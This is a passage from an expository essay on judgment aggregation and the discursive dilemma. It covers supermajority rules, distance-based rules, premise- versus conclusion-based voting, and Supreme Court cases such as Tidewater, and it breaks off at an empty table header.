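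List and Pettit suggest that discussion might bring members' views closer together, though they cite Cass Sunstein's work on group polarisation as a reason for doubt. The best evidence that it can do so concerns rankings of options rather than judgments. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) analysed nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens spends a weekend in moderated discussions and questions panels of experts. Before and after, participants ranked the options on issues such as Texan electricity supply and the future of the British monarchy. The researchers looked for the left–right order of the options that fitted the most people. An order fits a person who, on each side of their favourite, likes options less the further they lie from it.

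Across thirteen issues, the share of participants who fitted the best order rose by 10 percentage points on average. It rose from 49 to about 63 per cent on the seven issues that had attracted little public attention, and stayed at about 75 per cent on the three most prominent. The gains were larger among people who knew more about the issue at the end (15 points against 5). Participants did not come to agree more about which option was best, so the discussions seem to have given them a shared understanding of the choice, which alignment requires. But after a weekend of briefings and expert panels, more than a third of participants still did not fit the best order on the less prominent issues.

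Discussion can also create irrational group preferences instead of removing them. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, ran computer simulations of groups whose members exchange views and revise their rankings, and found that this tended to happen when the members were strongly biased towards their own opinions.

In *Group communication and the transformation of judgments* (2011), List proved that under some plausible conditions on how discussion changes people's judgments, nobody's judgments change at all. To avoid this result, he proposes that people discuss connected propositions together instead of one at a time. This gives the chair of a court or committee a reason to keep the debate on the contract open while members discuss the breach.

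Discussion may make conflicting votes rarer, but the group still needs to know what to do when they occur, so a designer should not rely on discussion alone.

### Letting one member or a small body decide

A group that always adopts one member's judgment set gives up only anonymity, but the other members' votes become irrelevant, so List and Pettit consider milder versions. The chosen member might decide only when the votes conflict, and the others might have a right of appeal to an independent body. List and Pettit see something like this in companies, where directors have the authority to keep the company's positions coherent whatever the shareholders think, but shareholders can revolt.

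Limiting the power to conflicts makes it rarer but no smaller when it applies. In the contract case, someone has to give up the majority's view on the contract, on the breach or on liability. If Judge C has that power and drops the majority's verdict, the defendant is liable. If Judge A has it and drops the finding of a breach, the defendant is not. Whoever resolves the conflict decides the case. (This version gives up systematicity as well as anonymity, because the group's judgment on a proposition now depends on whether the votes on other propositions conflict with it.)

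Handing the decision to a small body works only if that body has a sound procedure of its own, since three directors who vote by majority on each question can contradict themselves as a group, just as three judges can.

### Requiring more than a simple majority

A group willing to leave some questions open can raise the number of votes needed to accept a proposition. Requiring unanimity prevents contradictions, since the group then accepts only what every member believes. List and Pettit report a more useful threshold, which List had proved in 2001. With *k* issues on the agenda, the group's judgments are always consistent if it accepts only propositions that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members accept.

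This is because fewer than 1/*k* of the members reject any given proposition that the group accepts under this rule. The group can accept at most one answer to each issue, so it accepts at most *k* propositions. Even if different members rejected each one, they would add up to less than *k* × 1/*k* of the members, which is the whole group. At least one member therefore accepts everything the group accepts. Since that member's judgments are consistent, the group's are too.

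With three issues the threshold is more than two-thirds, so a committee of nine needs seven votes. Six would be too few because, if three members accept both *p* and *q*, three accept only *p* and three accept only *q*, then *p*, *q* and "not both" each get six votes, and the committee contradicts itself.

Seven votes prevent contradictions but leave gaps. Suppose five members accept both *p* and *q*, two accept only *p*, and two accept only *q*.

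| | Votes for | Votes against | Committee's judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *p* | 7 | 2 | Accepts |
| *q* | 7 | 2 | Accepts |
| *p* and *q* | 5 | 4 | None |

The committee accepts *p* and accepts *q* but has no view on whether both are true. List and Pettit note that it can safely add whatever follows from its judgments. It would then accept "*p* and *q*" with five votes, although a proposition that does not follow from the others needs seven, so it would also give up systematicity. It must not record the failed vote as a "no", because "*p*", "*q*" and "not both" cannot all be true.

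Counting issues can set the threshold higher than necessary. In the later version that List reviews, *k* is the size of the largest set of propositions on the agenda that contradict one another together but become consistent if any one is removed. If a board has ten questions to decide and the largest such set has three propositions, it needs a majority of just over two-thirds rather than just over nine-tenths.

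The drawback is stalemate. In the committee of nine, any three members can block a proposition. In a court of three, "more than two-thirds" means all three judges, so in the contract case the court would reach no judgment on the contract, the breach or liability. List thinks this approach may suit bodies with a strongly consensual culture and names the UN Security Council and the EU Council of Ministers. The Security Council's formal threshold, nine votes out of fifteen, is below two-thirds, so it depends on the permanent members' vetoes for much of its protection against contradiction. List and Pettit think few groups can get by if they leave questions open. They warn that a group which can act only when its members largely agree would usually be in "a state of suspended animation".

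### Why contradictory judgments are no guide to action

The remaining standards are consistency and closure. If the court gives up consistency and accepts both "liable" and "not liable", it would also have to accept that there was no contract and no breach, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. It would then endorse both answers to every question before it.

If the court gives up closure instead, it keeps its three majority judgments, and anyone who applies the law to its findings will reach the opposite verdict. The court then cannot use its own findings to explain to the claimant why the defendant owes nothing.

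The committee of nine also leaves out a consequence of its judgments, but unlike the court, it can add that consequence at any time without contradicting itself. That is why List and Pettit treat incompleteness as a workable compromise and think contradictory judgments could hardly guide action. List adds, following Pettit, that others can challenge a group's decisions, and the group can justify them, only if its judgments are consistent.

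### Finding the nearest consistent judgment set

A group that has to answer every question and wants its members to count equally must give up systematicity. It can give some propositions priority, as in the premise-based procedure, or let earlier decisions bind later ones. Since 2002, researchers have also developed rules for deciding all the propositions at once. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, observes that the field's first decade produced many impossibility results and very few usable rules. She suggests that this is partly because people outside the courts would rather talk until they agree.

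These newer rules give up independence, which Dietrich and List consider easier to question than equal treatment of members or consistent results. In their forecasting example, they ask why a panel's GDP figure should depend only on the experts' GDP estimates, when the experts' productivity and employment estimates also seem relevant.

Gabriella Pigozzi introduced distance-based rules to judgment aggregation in 2006, drawing on work in computer science on merging sets of beliefs. The usual version compares each consistent and complete judgment set with each member's, counts the questions on which they disagree, and adds up the totals. The group adopts the set with the lowest total. If the majority judgments are consistent, this is the same as majority voting, as *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) notes. In the contract case they are not, and the law leaves the court four sets to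 choose from:

| Possible judgment of the court | Disagreements with A | With B | With C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract, breach, liable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Contract, no breach, not liable | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| No contract, breach, not liable | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No contract, no breach, not liable | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

If the court could follow the majority on every question, there would be three disagreements in total, one for the judge in the minority on each vote. But those answers contradict one another, so the court has to overrule at least one majority, and overruling a 2–1 vote adds one disagreement. Three sets of answers overrule only one majority, so they tie at four. Answering "no" to everything overrules two majorities and so scores five.

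The three tied sets are the ones the three judges already held, so the rule has eliminated only a view that nobody held. One of the three makes the defendant liable and two do not. The court needs a way to break the tie. *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation* (2016) describes a simple method in which the group ranks all possible judgment sets in advance and adopts the highest-ranked of those that tie. A court that ranks "contract, breach, liable" first will find against the defendant in every case with this pattern of votes, so whoever writes the ranking in effect decides those cases.

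A tie matters less when the tied sets lead to the same decision. In the workplace example, the three employees' own judgment sets tie with a score of four, and every other set scores more. Under all three, the employees reject the pay sacrifice and keep their pay rise, so the tie leaves open only which of the three reasons to give.

Ties are also less likely when majorities differ in size. Duddy and Piggins (2012) question the usual way of counting disagreements in *A measure of distance between judgment sets*, and their slides on the subject include a group of seven. Two members accept *p* and *q*, two accept only *p*, and three accept only *q*. Majorities accept *p* by 4–3 and *q* by 5–2, and reject "*p* and *q*" by 5–2. The nearest consistent set overrules the narrowest majority by rejecting *p*, while accepting *q* and rejecting "*p* and *q*". It has eight disagreements with the members'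 judgments, against ten or more for the other consistent sets.

Duddy and Piggins object that this way of counting counts some disagreements twice. If Judge C changed her mind about the breach, she would also have to change her mind about liability, so her difference from Judge A should count as one disagreement. They propose counting the smallest number of logically coherent changes needed to get from one judgment set to another. In the contract case, "contract, breach, liable" scores two, the other judges' sets score three each, and "no" to everything scores four. This breaks the tie, and the defendant is liable. Under their measure, the group of seven accepts *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*".

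On agendas like these, where the conclusion is simply "*p* and *q*", their count is equivalent to counting disagreements about the premises alone. It therefore always gives the same result as the premise-based procedure, although the two can differ for other kinds of conclusion. Whether their count corrects an error depends on whether members' votes on the conclusion should carry any independent weight. A designer who picks a measure of distance also takes a position on that question.

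Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010), in *A General Method for Deciding About Logically Constrained Issues*, propose another method, which can leave questions open. They start from the share of members who accept each proposition and the share who accept its negation. If a proposition follows from others, they raise its support, where necessary, to match that of the least supported of them. They repeat this until the numbers stop changing. The group then accepts a proposition if it has more support than its negation, rejects it if it has less, and leaves it undecided if the two are equal.

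In the group of seven, support for *p* stays at four-sevenths, but support for not-*p* rises to five-sevenths, because not-*p* follows from *q* and "not both", which each have five-sevenths support. The group therefore rejects *p*, as it does under the usual distance-based rule. The employees reject the pay sacrifice and leave all three reasons undecided. In the contract case, every proposition and its negation end up with two-thirds support, so the court reaches no judgment on any of them. That reflects how evenly the judges are split, but the court would still have to find for one of the parties.

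## Voting on the premises

The contract case leaves the distance-based rules with a tie. The judges can avoid it by agreeing beforehand that their votes on the contract and the breach will count and their votes on liability will not. This is the premise-based procedure, and a group can carry it out in five steps:

1. List every proposition the group must judge.
2. Agree which of them are premises. The others are conclusions.
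3. Check that the premises are logically independent, meaning that a person could consistently give any combination of answers to them.
4. Vote on each premise and accept the majority's answer.
5. Accept or reject each conclusion according to what follows from those answers.

Suppose the number of members, *n*, is odd. Let *P* be the set of premises and their negations, and *C* the set of conclusions and their negations. In the notation of *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, the group first collects the propositions in *P* that most members accept, Δ = {φ ∈ *P* : at least (*n* + 1)/2 members accept φ}. It then adds the propositions in *C* that follow from Δ, which gives the judgment set Δ ∪ {φ ∈ *C* : Δ ⊨ φ}. In the contract case, Δ contains *p* and *q*, and *r* follows from them under the law, so the group finds the defendant liable.

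Premise-based voting gives a consistent result for every profile exactly when majority voting on the premises alone never produces a contradiction. Independent premises guarantee this, because the only possible contradiction among them is between a premise and its negation. But the premises need not be independent. A committee can safely use "spend at least one million" and "spend at least two million" as premises, although the second implies the first.

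The result is complete if the answers to the premises always settle every conclusion. A group with an even number of members can tie on a premise, which may leave a conclusion unsettled. If four judges find that there was a contract but split two to two on whether it was breached, they have no verdict. If they find that there was no contract, the tie doesn't matter, because the defendant is not liable either way.

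Checking a long list of interlocking premises for consistency can take too much computation to be practical. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* therefore breaks every proposition into its simplest parts, puts all the parts on the agenda, and uses only those as premises. Both guarantees then hold for any odd number of members, and the result can be computed quickly.

### Which propositions are the premises?

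The second step is the hardest. Sometimes an outside authority has already taken it, as when a university gives a promotions committee its criteria or a benefactor writes a trust's instructions. Other groups have to take this step themselves, and Slavkovik points out that some agendas do not divide into premises and conclusions.

Even the contract case offers a choice if the judges also vote on the legal rule, as they do in List and Pettit's version. The rule is that a defendant is liable if and only if there was a contract and a breach. Suppose all three judges accept the rule and vote on everything else as before.

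| Premises | What the court accepts | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract, breach, legal rule | Contract, breach, legal rule | Liable |
| Contract, breach, liability | Contract, breach, and that the legal rule is false | Not liable |
| Contract, breach | Contract, breach | None |

All three sets of premises pass the test of independence. The second is a bad choice here because it makes the court reject a rule that every judge accepts, as Dietrich and Mongin (2010) observe in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*. The third leaves the verdict open, since the court could still accept both the rule and liability or reject both. Dietrich and Mongin think this choice has some merit, because judges in the British and American common law sometimes revise their view of the law in light of a case.

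Outside a court, it is often unclear which proposition supports which. In List's example of a government budget, most members accept that the government can afford a deficit, and most accept that if it can, it should spend more on health care, but most reject the extra spending. One minister might accept the first two propositions and conclude that the government should spend more. Another might start from the premise that the extra spending is wrong, being surer of that than of anything else on the agenda, and conclude that an affordable deficit is no reason to spend more.

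If the government votes on the deficit and on the "if … then" proposition, it spends more on health care. If it votes on the deficit and on the spending, it doesn't spend more, and it rejects the "if … then" proposition. Both are ordinary ways of reasoning, and neither is logically better.

Members can also agree on the conclusion and its grounds but disagree about how finely to divide the grounds. Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz pointed out that the premise-based procedure can give different results depending on the division. *Decision Framing in Judgment Aggregation* (Cariani, Pauly and Snyder, 2007) illustrates this with a conclusion of the form "*A* and *B* are both true or both false, and so are *C* and *D*". For example, a housing committee might let Ana and Ben share a flat only if they are alike in whether they smoke and alike in whether they get up early.

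| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana smokes? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, 2–1 |
| Ben smokes? | Yes | No | No | No, 2–1 |
| Alike on smoking? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, 2–1 |
| Ana gets up early? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, 3–0 |
| Ben gets up early? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, 2–1 |
| Alike on hours? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, 2–1 |
| Share a flat? | Yes | No | No | No, 2–1 |

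If the committee votes on the four facts about the applicants, it finds that Ana smokes and Ben does not, so they can't share. If it votes on the two points of likeness, both pass, so the applicants can share. The argument for voting on likeness is that the committee's rule mentions only that, but the argument for voting on the facts is that members learned those from the interviews. Members 1 and 2 agree that the applicants are alike on smoking, but one thinks that both smoke and the other thinks that neither does.

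What counts as simple depends on the wording, so breaking everything into its simplest parts does not settle the matter. Someone who knows whether Ana smokes and whether Ben smokes knows as much as someone who knows whether Ana smokes and whether the two are alike in this respect. Yet the committee concludes that Ben does not smoke if it votes on the first pair, and that he does if it votes on the second. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008) argue that a rule should give the same result under every equivalent wording. Premise-based majority voting fails this test, so a group that uses it should fix the wording of its premises before anyone knows how the members will vote.

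### How far premise votes can respect unanimity

Dietrich and Mongin asked whether a group can vote on premises and still give some weight to what members think of the conclusion. They require independence only for the premises. On conclusions, the group must accept whatever every member accepts, but it need not follow a majority.

When a conclusion requires two premises and the law or criterion is fixed, majority voting on the premises meets both demands. If every member rejects the conclusion, each accepts at most one premise, so the premises cannot both win a majority. With three premises, all of them can win majorities even when every member rejects the conclusion. This is how the employees in Pettit's workplace example end up with a pay sacrifice that they all oppose.

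The difference lies in the sets of propositions that are inconsistent together but become consistent if any one is dropped. "The danger is serious", "the measure is effective", "the loss is bearable" and "we should keep our pay rise" form such a set, and three of the four are premises. Dietrich and Mongin consider groups of three or more whose propositions include such a set, with at least three premises in it. They prove that if the group applies the same standard to every premise and its negation, never stops accepting a premise because one more member supports it, and always reaches complete and consistent judgments that respect unanimity, then a single member dictates its judgments on the premises.

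The employees can avoid this problem by making premises harder to accept than to reject. Suppose the company accepts a premise only when more than two-thirds of the employees do, and otherwise rejects it. As with the supermajority rules described earlier, if all three premises pass, at least one employee accepts them all, so the company can never impose a sacrifice that everyone opposes. In a company of 100, each premise needs 67 votes. But this means 34 employees can commit the company to the view that the danger is not serious when the other 66 think it is.

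This escape also fails when the premises are more closely linked. Dietrich and Mongin add the two conditions from the earlier dictatorship theorems, applied to the premises. The agenda must be even-number-negatable by changing premises alone, and chains of inferences must link every premise to every other. Under all these conditions, any rule that judges each premise separately and respects unanimity makes one member a dictator on the premises, even if it applies different standards to different premises. If the premises also settle every conclusion, that member decides everything. If the group treats its whole agenda as premises, the result is the earlier theorem for independence.

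A court that votes on the contract, the breach and the legal rule meets all of these conditions, provided "if and only if" has its standard logical meaning. Its majority judgments can easily be inconsistent. For example, Judge A may deny only the breach, Judge B only the contract, and Judge C only the rule. All three find for the defendant, yet majorities accept the contract, the breach and the rule, which together imply that the defendant is liable.

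Dietrich and Mongin doubt that the standard meaning suits a legal rule. It has the odd consequence that a judge who rejects the rule and finds no contract must hold the defendant liable, because in standard logic rejecting the rule means that its two sides have opposite truth values. They prefer to read the rule as a claim about what the law requires, so that rejecting it leaves the verdict open. On that reading, non-dictatorial aggregation rules become available again, even for the premises. Majority voting on the premises still does not work, because it can overrule a unanimous court.

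### Answering for reasons

In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit (2001) argues that a group should vote on premises even though doing so will sometimes overrule its members. Deliberative democrats hold that all members should have a vote, and that they should discuss the matter openly before voting on what is good for the group as a whole. Pettit observes that this ideal leaves open whether members should vote on the premises or on the conclusion.

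His answer comes from republican political theory, in which people are free when nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their lives. Governments, employers and committees have to interfere to some extent, but their power is less arbitrary if the people it affects can ask for the reasons behind a decision, challenge those reasons and expect a fair hearing. Such challenges work only if the body's reasons govern its decisions.

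A group that votes on premises meets this requirement. Anyone who persuades it that a premise is false can expect the decision to change. A group that votes on conclusions may judge that the danger is serious, that the safety measure is effective, and that these two points settle the question, yet still vote against the measure. Pettit calls such a group "inherently unconversable", because arguing with it from its own views is useless. He compares it to a person who thinks that a car is desirable and that a Volvo is the most desirable car, but who declines to buy one and can't say what is wrong with either thought.

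Judges already give their own reasons, so it may be enough for outsiders to challenge each member separately. Pettit replies that a group outlasts its members and that many groups are too large for anyone to question every member. Neither point has much force for a bench of three judges, but his further reply does. A vote on the conclusion depends partly on how much the majorities for the different premises overlap, and that overlap is not a reason for or against any conclusion. In the contract case, the claimant can convince a majority that there was a contract and a majority that there was a breach, and still lose because the two majorities are not made up of the same judges.

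Pettit's argument is only as strong as the group's choice of premises. The housing committee can vote that Ana and Ben are alike on smoking, even though majorities of its members would say, if asked, that Ana smokes and Ben does not. Voting on premises makes a group answerable for the reasons it has voted on, but those reasons can still conflict with the majority's answers to any question they depend on.

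Pettit also thinks that voting on premises makes members more careful. A member who votes only on the conclusion can hide a prejudice, or can stop thinking after finding one premise that fails. (Members can still lie about a premise to get the conclusion they want, and whether the procedure is more accurate depends partly on whether being right for the wrong reasons counts.)

### When every member rejects the result

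The workplace case is a hard test of Pettit's argument. The employees own the company and none of them wants to give up the pay rise, so it is hard to see on whose behalf the company would be acting if it took the money.

One can defend the procedure by asking how the employees would explain to a safety engineer why they turned the measure down. Employee A would answer that it doesn't work, B that the danger is slight, and C that the loss of pay is too great. Two of the three employees reject each of these answers. They agree on the decision but share no reason for it, so the engineer could win a majority on every point and still lose the vote. The employees themselves should not give their unanimity much weight either. A believes that the danger is serious and the loss bearable, and so must think that B and C oppose the sacrifice for mistaken reasons.

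This is a good answer for a group that has to apply common criteria. If most members of a promotions committee think a candidate meets the standard for research, and most think the same about teaching and about administration, the candidate has a strong claim to promotion, even if every member would have refused it, each for a different reason.

Voting on the premises is less convincing for the employees, because one of their three questions is not really a shared one. Pettit describes the third premise as whether the loss is bearable for members individually, and C can judge C's own case better than A and B can. If the employees think that nobody should suffer an unbearable loss, they should let any one of them block that premise. C's vote would then stop the sacrifice, and the company could explain why.

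The premise-based procedure can produce a decision that every judge rejects. Suppose any one of three grounds entitles an appellant to a retrial, and each of three judges accepts a different one and rejects the other two. All three think the law requires a retrial, but a majority rejects each ground, so the procedure refuses the retrial. Pettit discusses a milder case, in which there are two grounds and two of the three judges favour a retrial, and admits that refusing it there is implausible. He suggests three remedies. The court could treat the vote for a retrial as more compelling than the votes on the grounds, and revise one of those. It could vote on the single proposition that at least one ground is present. Or it could dismiss only the grounds that every judge rejects, because denying a retrial to someone who deserves it is the worse mistake.

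Each remedy gives the appellant a retrial, but they differ in how well they preserve the discipline Pettit wants. Voting on whether at least one ground is present amounts to voting on the conclusion. Revising a premise after the count lets the court choose the outcome whenever its votes conflict. Dismissing only the grounds that all the judges reject is safer, since the court can adopt that standard before it hears any case and apply it whether or not it likes the result. Kornhauser and Sager propose instead that a court in doubt should take a further vote on which procedure to follow and justify its choice with reasons that a majority accepts.

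In a 2012 reply to critics of their book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit reject the common reading that they recommend the premise-based procedure as the default for groups. Pettit had already left room for other methods in 2001, when he defended collectivising reason, which a group can also do by giving up a premise to keep its conclusion. The misreading is understandable, because Pettit also argued in 2003 that groups with lasting purposes will usually let their earlier judgments dictate later ones. He reasoned that nobody could take seriously a group that dropped an old commitment every time it conflicted with a new vote. He added that such groups may still drop one occasionally.

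## Voting on the conclusion

A group can avoid having to defend or abandon its premises by never voting on them. The conclusion-based procedure has four steps:

1. The group agrees which proposition settles what it will do. That proposition is the conclusion.
2. Each member judges the premises and works out what follows from them.
3. The group votes on the conclusion and accepts the majority's answer.
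4. The group records no judgment on the premises.

In the contract case, the court's judgment set contains only not-*r*, so the court has given up completeness. With an odd number of members, it always reaches a decision, unlike a group that requires a large majority.

When a group votes only on the conclusion, it may reach a decision without agreed reasons, but only if the decision goes a certain way. If the conclusion requires every premise, as liability does, a majority that accepts it also accepts each premise, so the group can publish agreed findings. When a majority rejects the conclusion, there may be no single premise that most members reject. A promotions committee that requires candidates to meet every criterion can therefore always give a successful candidate agreed reasons, but may have none to give an unsuccessful one. If any one of several grounds is enough, a refusal comes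 with agreed reasons and an acceptance may not.

A group that votes only on what to do can also make inconsistent decisions when those decisions are linked. Suppose one councillor wants a library, another wants a swimming pool, and both think the town can afford only one project, while a third councillor wants both. Majorities then vote for the library, for the pool, and for building only one of them.

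### When a decision is enough

Groups that combine their members' wishes seldom need shared reasons. Kornhauser and Sager imagine three friends who must choose between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care only about the food, but Patricia thinks the bistro cooks better and Lisa prefers the ribs. Jane also prefers the ribs, but she wants to eat somewhere close, and the bistro is round the corner. Two of the three therefore want the bistro. If the friends voted on reasons, however, one majority would say that quality should decide, another that the ribs are better, and they would go to the rib restaurant.

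Kornhauser and Sager think it would be bizarre to stop Jane from voting for the nearer place because the others care about something else. If Lisa objects, her friends can answer that they counted everyone's wish equally and that more of them got what they wanted. This supports using majority rule no matter why people voted as they did. Kornhauser and Sager think the same holds for many choices legislatures make about which projects to fund.

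Shared reasons can also be unnecessary when members are making judgments. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List (2006) describes a legislature whose members all want to protect a natural habitat. Some care about its beauty, others about its rare species, its religious significance, its value to tourism or the drugs that its plants might yield. The legislators try to write a declaration explaining why they are protecting it, but a majority rejects every draft. If each reason would be enough to justify protection and the legislature votes on the reasons, it will not protect the habitat, even though every member wants to.

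List uses the example to compare two views of what citizens must agree on. On the view he calls *minimal liberal*, they need to agree only on actions and policies and should keep their reasons private. Once they agree on what to do, settling the reasons is unnecessary, may be impossible and can do harm. For example, an atheist who supports protecting the habitat may object if the state protects it out of respect for God's creation. The conclusion-based procedure fits this view.

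The *comprehensive deliberative* view goes with the premise-based procedure. Its supporters hold that a majority might back a policy out of passing passion or for no good reason. They therefore want citizens to decide publicly on the reasons as well, and they want those reasons to be coherent with one another and with the decision. Pettit's argument that a group must be answerable for its reasons fits this view. List presents the deliberative and minimal views as extremes and places most theorists somewhere between them. William Riker's liberalism is closer to the minimal end, Pettit and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin are closer to the deliberative end, and John Rawls takes a compromise position.

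Reasons come in layers, and this matters to the choice between the two views. List mentions a liberal state whose citizens agree that people have inalienable rights but disagree about where those rights come from. The state can list the rights and apply the list to new cases without saying whether they come from God, reason or human nature. Cass Sunstein calls such agreements "incompletely theorized" and thinks judges often do well to reach them. These judges leave the deep theory open but still agree on a modest explanation of the result. A group that votes only on the conclusion may not agree on any explanation.

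Kornhauser and Sager doubt that a general ideal of coherence is enough to favour voting on the reasons over voting on the conclusion. A group whose votes conflict can make either its reasons or its outcomes coherent, but not both, so asking it to behave like one rational person doesn't tell it which to choose. A defender of either procedure needs a further argument about the kind of decision at hand.

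### The Tidewater case

A court has to settle the dispute before it and also give guidance to later courts. In the American case *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* (1949), the judges reached a decision without agreeing on the reason for it.

In 1940 Congress passed an Act that let citizens of the District of Columbia sue citizens of the states in federal courts, even if the dispute involved no federal law. Article III of the Constitution lists the cases that federal courts may hear, including disputes "between Citizens of different States". Chief Justice John Marshall had concluded early in the nineteenth century that the District was not a state, and for 136 years its citizens could not bring such suits in the federal courts of the states. When an insurance company from the District sued a Virginia company in Maryland, the trial court and the court of appeals both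 held the Act unconstitutional.

The Supreme Court could uphold the Act on either of two grounds. It could decide that the District counts as a state under Article III after all, or that Congress may open the courts to the District's citizens under its Article I power to govern the District.

| Justices | Does the District count as a state under Article III? | Is the Article I power enough? | Is the Act valid? |
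| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jackson, Black, Burton | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rutledge, Murphy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vinson, Douglas, Frankfurter, Reed | No | No | No |
| Majority | No, 7–2 | No, 6–3 | Yes, 5–4 |

The Court upheld the Act by five votes to four, although seven justices rejected one ground for doing so and six rejected the other. The case has the same structure as the retrial case, so the Court would have struck down the Act under the premise-based procedure.

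Justice Robert Jackson announced the judgment, but six of the nine justices rejected the central argument of his opinion. Justice Wiley Rutledge joined him in the result but wrote that "I strongly dissent from the reasons assigned to support it". He thought it better to leave Marshall's error in place than to uphold the Act on Jackson's ground. He also wrote that he would have voted the other way if he had agreed with Jackson about Article III. Seven justices took Jackson's view of Article III. If Rutledge and Murphy had treated that majority's answer as settled, the Court would have struck down the Act by six votes to three.

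A court facing the same question could rely on the result alone. A week later the Supreme Court sent a similar suit back to another court of appeals, which had also held the Act invalid, and told it to reconsider in light of *Tidewater*. The result was less helpful to a court facing a slightly different question. If Congress used some other Article I power to give federal courts cases that are not on Article III's list, Jackson's opinion would support the law, but six justices rejected his argument. The legal scholars David Post and Steven Salop found that some later courts followed the votes on the grounds and others followed the outcome.

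Even a unanimous vote on the outcome may not give a group a reason that most of its members accept. *Burnham v. Superior Court* (1990), which *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* also treats as a discursive dilemma, concerned a New Jersey man who received divorce papers while visiting California. All nine justices held that a California court could hear the suit, though Justice John Paul Stevens suggested that even this easy case might make bad law. Some justices relied on the long tradition of allowing such suits and others on whether the suit was fair to the man, and neither explanation won five votes.

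### How many such decisions there are

The political scientist Matthew Hitt made the most systematic search for cases like *Tidewater* in his 2014 doctoral thesis. In *Measuring Precedent in a Judicial Hierarchy* (2016), he defines them as decisions in which a majority of the justices votes for a judgment even though a majority rejects each possible rationale for it. He found 146 at the Supreme Court between 1946 and 2010, or a little over two a year.

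*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* describes how Hitt filtered the Court's decisions to avoid reading every one for this pattern. He used a database of the decisions and a set of scores that place each justice on a scale from left to right. He kept cases with a plurality opinion, meaning that no opinion had the support of five justices, if they also raised several legal issues or the justices had not divided neatly into left and right over the outcome, or both. The second condition fits List's result about alignment, that majority votes cannot conflict if the justices line up in the same order on every question. The filters left 155 decisions, and 146 remained after Hitt coded them by hand.

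Few of the 155 cases dropped out, so the filters evidently picked out the right kind of case, but this doesn't show how many they missed. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a second search, for a special kind of dilemma in which justices disagree about the deeper grounds but a majority shares an intermediate reason. Hitt's list contained five. The researchers searched court records with a language model, checked the results by hand, and found eleven more. At least two of those came after 2010, but the others suggest that Hitt's filters or his definition left some cases out.

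Other scholars treat such cases as rare. Friedman and Weymark (2021), in *Precedent-Based Judgment Aggregation in the U.S. Supreme Court*, find it surprising that researchers have identified so few, given how often the justices have to explain their votes in hard cases. One reason they give is that the justices vote on the outcome first and write or join opinions afterward. A justice who accepts one ground may never mention the other, so nobody can fill in the table. *Tidewater* is unusually clear because each side explained why the other was wrong. The difference between "very few" and 146 probably depends in part on how much a justice must say before a scholar counts a ground as rejected.

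Friedman and Weymark study a type of conflict that the legal scholar David Cohen identified. A majority of the justices hold that an earlier decision is good law, and a majority hold that it applies to the case, but a majority decline to follow it. Cohen found eleven examples before 2010, and Friedman and Weymark add a possible twelfth from 2012.

A court can make fewer such decisions if it leaves more questions undecided. Hitt, in *Inconsistency and Indecision in the United States Supreme Court* (2019), argues that the Supreme Court used to put settling disputes first but now gives priority to consistent doctrine, and so leaves more legal questions unresolved. A committee makes the same trade-off when it raises its voting threshold.

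### Letting the judges vote on the procedure

Post and Salop want courts to vote in a way that makes these conflicts impossible, while the legal scholar John Rogers would keep the majority's verdict even when the votes on the issues don't support it. Kornhauser and Sager think neither method is always better. In their 1993 article, they propose that judges who face a conflict discuss it openly and then take a *metavote* on whether to count the votes on the issues or on the outcome. They object to the usual practice because it lets an unconsidered choice of voting method decide cases that the court should decide on their merits.

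They list five things for the judges to consider:

- whether the outcome or the rationale matters more in this case
- whether the issues are independent of one another
- how serious the consequences of the outcome are
- what the decision means for the management of the courts below
- what it means for the court's own internal management

In *Tidewater*, most of these considerations seem to favour counting the votes on the issues. Jackson himself wrote that the Act affected only the mechanics of administering justice. The defendant admitted that the plaintiff could sue it in some court, so only the choice of court was at stake for the parties, but the rationale mattered to every federal trial court in the country. With a criminal conviction, the considerations might well favour counting the judges' verdicts instead. If a majority of judges think that a defendant should go free, the seriousness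 of the punishment is a strong reason to count their verdicts.

However, by the time of the metavote, the judges know which method produces which result. Suppose each judge votes for the method that leads to the verdict that judge thinks right. The majority on the verdict will then vote to count verdicts, and they will win. In the contract case, Judges A and B would choose the conclusion-based procedure and Judge C would lose again. In *Tidewater*, a method that struck down the Act could have won only with the vote of at least one of the five justices who thought the Act valid. The metavote therefore makes a difference only if some judges are willing to vote for a method that leads to a verdict they think wrong.

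The judges may also disagree about why they prefer a method. One may want to count verdicts because the stakes are high, and another because the lower courts need no guidance. The five considerations then act as premises, and the votes on them can conflict with the vote on the method. If a court chooses a method for each case, it may also treat two defendants differently even though the judges split the same way in both cases. A group can avoid most of these problems by going through the five considerations for each type of decision it makes and fixing the method before it hears any case.

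### Which procedure people prefer

A metavote would be more reassuring if people had firm views about the two procedures. The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon ran the first experiments on this question. In Bonnefon (2007), *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, 1,092 people read about seven administrators who had to decide whether to move an employee to a post that required someone young and trilingual. Four administrators thought the employee was young, four thought the employee was trilingual, and only two thought both. Participants read descriptions of the two procedures and marked on a five-point scale which one they agreed with more.

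Each participant read one of four versions. The post was either in high demand or one that nobody wanted. The requirements were either youth and three languages, or youth and long experience of managing teams, which young people rarely have. The table shows the share of participants who clearly preferred voting on each requirement separately.

| | Requirements easy to combine | Requirements hard to combine |
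| --- | --- | --- |
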